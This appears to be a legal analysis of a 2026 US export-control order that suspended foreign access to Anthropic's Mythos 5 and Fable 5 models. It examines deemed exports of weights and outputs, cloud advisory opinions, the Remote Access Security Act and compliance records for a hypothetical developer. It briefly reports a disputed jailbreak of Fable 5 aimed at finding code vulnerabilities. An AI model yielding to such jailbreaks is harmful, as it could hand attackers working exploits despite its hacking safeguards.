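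In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some models on its list of controlled technology. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the rule exempted openly published weights because nobody could contain them after publication. The rule would have made it fairly clear to a developer that its secret weights were controlled. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation, and BIS did not enforce it. The department therefore had no working control on weights to cite when it wrote to Anthropic 13 months later.

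### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group.

Within three days, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had reportedly warned officials about a jailbreak for Fable 5. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable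 5* (2026) described a much milder jailbreak, in which a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because BIS uses it to inform one company privately that a transaction now needs a licence. No earlier letter had covered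 every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, many in China.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night because it could not reliably tell who was foreign. Even a good check would have left it exposed. Suppose Tarn has 10 million customers, 4 million of them foreign, and its check wrongly passes one foreign customer in a thousand:

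4,000,000 × 0.001 = 4,000 people

Each of those 4,000 people could be a separate violation.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. The table shows which models still needed a licence after each decision.

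| Decision | Anthropic's foreign employees | Listed organisations and their foreign employees | Other foreign persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Both | Both | Both |
| 26 June | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Both |
| 30 June | Neither | Neither | Neither |

For four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards. If the two share their weights, the exemption had already given her access to the technology that the remaining control was meant to withhold. The second letter makes more sense as a decision about which customers could use which product.

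Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Fable 5 returned with new classifiers, which detect and block certain requests, and that some routine coding tasks would temporarily go to an older model. Anthropic also agreed to give the government models to test before release. Neither side said which of these changes had satisfied the department.

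### Inside Anthropic during the 18 days

There appears to be no public account of how Anthropic handled its own staff's access. In its statement, the company acknowledged that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", but announced only that it was removing the models from customers and users. It may have cut off its foreign employees, cut off all staff, or obtained licences for some people. The exemption of 26 June suggests that foreign employees were still restricted from using Mythos 5 until then, but it does not show how the company enforced the restriction.

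Anthropic could have worked out which employees the order covered much more easily than which customers, since an employer normally has immigration records for its staff. It would have had to apply the letter's legal term, "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents, such as a German with a green card living in California. The company instead wrote of "foreign nationals", which in ordinary speech includes them.

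*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order restricted new transfers, so it would not have affected what those researchers already knew or any copies they had already made.

### Employees with weights and customers with answers

The letter applied to "the Mythos or Fable models" without distinguishing read access from use access, although the case for calling read access a deemed export is much stronger than for use access.

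Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that access to them is probably a release. The definition also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, so giving someone the file may count because they can run the model, even if looking at a trillion numbers would not "reveal" much to them.

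A harder objection is that weights resemble object code, since computers run them and people cannot read them. If a court accepted the comparison, Tarn could give its weights to a foreign engineer in California without making a deemed export, though sending them to Canada would still be an export. The comparison is imperfect, because object code is translated from code a programmer wrote and weights are not. The Diffusion Rule classed weights as technology, which would have helped the government if the rule had been in force.

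Even for weights, giving someone access may not count as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. If Tarn's administrator is Canadian and has access to the weights, then on this view Tarn has exported nothing until she uses that access. If she opens the files with a password or decryption key, the regulations require the same authorisation as exporting the weights to her would. A security team also has to consider files that people could open but haven't.

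Customers have less access to the weights than any of these employees, and the Commerce Department had said for years, in three advisory opinions, that using someone else's computer is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website when it wrote to Anthropic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service is outside the export regulations and the company need not ask about a customer's nationality. Two years later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), the Bureau decided that a provider also needs no deemed-export licence for foreign administrators who maintain its systems, even if they monitor customers' controlled data.

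The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closest to Anthropic's business. It dealt with people abroad who use a program on an American server without downloading it. They send in data and receive the processed result, and BIS found that this involves no export of software. A person who sends Claude a prompt and gets a reply is doing much the same thing. The opinions are advice on particular facts and would not necessarily bind a court, but a company could reasonably have relied on them.

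The second opinion also bears on the dispute about who counts as an insider at a cloud company. Under that opinion, the host does not make an export when its foreign technicians see a customer's files, but the opinion leaves unclear whether the customer does. If Tarn stored its weights unencrypted and a French technician at its American host opened them, Tarn might still have to explain that access under an order like the one of 12 June.

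### What the government could answer

Commerce never had to defend the order in court, but lawyers have worked out arguments it might have made. One is that the 2014 opinion is too literal. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* complained at the time that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server gets the same use from it as one who installs it at home. This seems right for hacking, because a spy who wants a working attack does not care where the model runs. But Anthropic could still cut off the spy's access, as it did for every customer on 12 June, and it could not do that to someone with a copy of the model.

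The government could also cite distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a rival abroad can do this, access to a model's answers may in time be worth nearly as much as its weights. Anthropic would have found this argument awkward to dispute, since it has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models in this way.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two replies to the concern about distillation. First, the risk concerns what a user might later extract, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Second, the regulations already deal with a similar risk. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The paper argues that the risk of laborious extraction from a model's answers should not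 be treated more strictly.

The second reply works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for those abroad, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code overseas is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to argue instead that it sends them answers and keeps the program. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it fits poorly with a rule about revealing technology.

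The government's best argument is probably that the model's answers may count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Mythos 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the text could be technology, and the company would plainly have released it to whoever read it. Rozenshtein raised this possibility, and the 2014 opinion allows for it, stating that "there may be export of technology" even where there is no export of software.

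This would support a control on dangerous answers, but the order was far broader. Most of what a model writes has nothing to do with hacking, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or use. The government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

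### The choice of nationality as the test

The regulation that Lutnick cited was also an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That fear was plausible given what Mythos 5 could reportedly do, but the licence requirement applied equally to civilians in countries such as Norway. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* criticises the order for preventing French or British security teams from using the models to defend a power grid while doing nothing to stop American criminals from using them.

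Four members of the House, two from each party, also raised the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the department's "is informed" letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he explained this by comparing such letters with ordinary licence applications, which does not answer the question about emerging technologies.

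Some commentators suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks. If the department had published a control based on a model's abilities, as Mayer Brown suggests it could, every developer would have faced the same test and the suspicion would have been easier to dismiss.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

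The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. It also argued that a model's output is informational material, which is exempt from some US sanctions law. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge never ruled.

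Congress was working on the same question before the models existed. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power over foreigners who use controlled items through a network. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres because they cannot buy them.

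The bill weakens the government's position on the June order, because Congress would have little need to grant a power the department already had. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says the present statute does not explicitly address remote access. A government lawyer could reply that the bill only confirms an existing power, but that would be hard to reconcile with the three advisory opinions.

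The House text, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, defines remote access as a foreign person's access "from a location other than where the item is physically located". This would clearly cover a user in Paris. It would apparently also cover a Canadian employee in San Francisco if the servers were in Oregon, but perhaps not if she worked in the same building as them. The Secretary would also have to determine that the use of the item could pose a serious risk. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the Senate's version as too narrow even for cloud computing, so that version might not cover models at all. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and has made no reported progress since.

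The department has not ruled out another such order. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary review of new models the president had set up in June. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 3 August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, on what legal authority, and how a company could contest such an order.

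### What Tarn would need to record

A developer that received a similar letter tomorrow would have hours to comply, and what it had to look up would depend on how it read the law. Suppose 60 people at Tarn may request access to the weights, and 20 of them are foreign persons. If only the weights count as technology, Tarn has to suspend those 20 accounts. If the model's answers also count, it has to find every foreign person who can get a reply from the model, including customers.

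For the shorter list, each person's record needs to show whether they are a citizen, permanent resident, protected person or foreign person, with the latest country of citizenship or residency and the date it last changed. An employee can go from foreign person to permanent resident overnight. Employment status can matter too. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that a licence to share technology with a foreign company can also cover that company's permanent and regular employees while they are on temporary assignment in the United States. A contractor working alongside them might need a separate licence.

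Because potential access is not a release, Tarn also needs a log of who opened or copied the weights. An investigator would want to know whether the Canadian administrator read the files last March, and a list of permissions would show only that she could have. Two-party authorisation produces part of this record, but the second person would also have to check the requester's status or licence before approving, and such systems do not require this check unless someone adds the rule.

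The longer list is much more difficult because people can receive a model's answers indirectly. Even if an American developer directs Tarn's coding agent, an Indian colleague receives the model's answers when she reads a channel where the agent posts its work. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to trace these indirect routes, including internal tools, agents and software that automatically switches to the newest model, and to record when they cut off access and which model they used instead. None of these measures would work if employees shared accounts.

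Foreign companies that use the model have the same problem. If a firm in France passes controlled technology to an employee from Brazil, US law can treat this as a re-export to Brazil. Tarn would have to rely on the French firm to know its employees' nationalities, as it relies on its host to know who enters the server room.

A sudden nationality rule could also lock Tarn out of its own files. Suppose Tarn has split its decryption key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it, and three of the five are foreign persons. A holder can supply a share without seeing the weights, so the law might allow all five to continue. But a cautious lawyer would suspend the three foreign holders until their legal position was clear, and the other two could not decrypt the weights. Tarn can avoid this by checking the holders' status when it hands out the shares.
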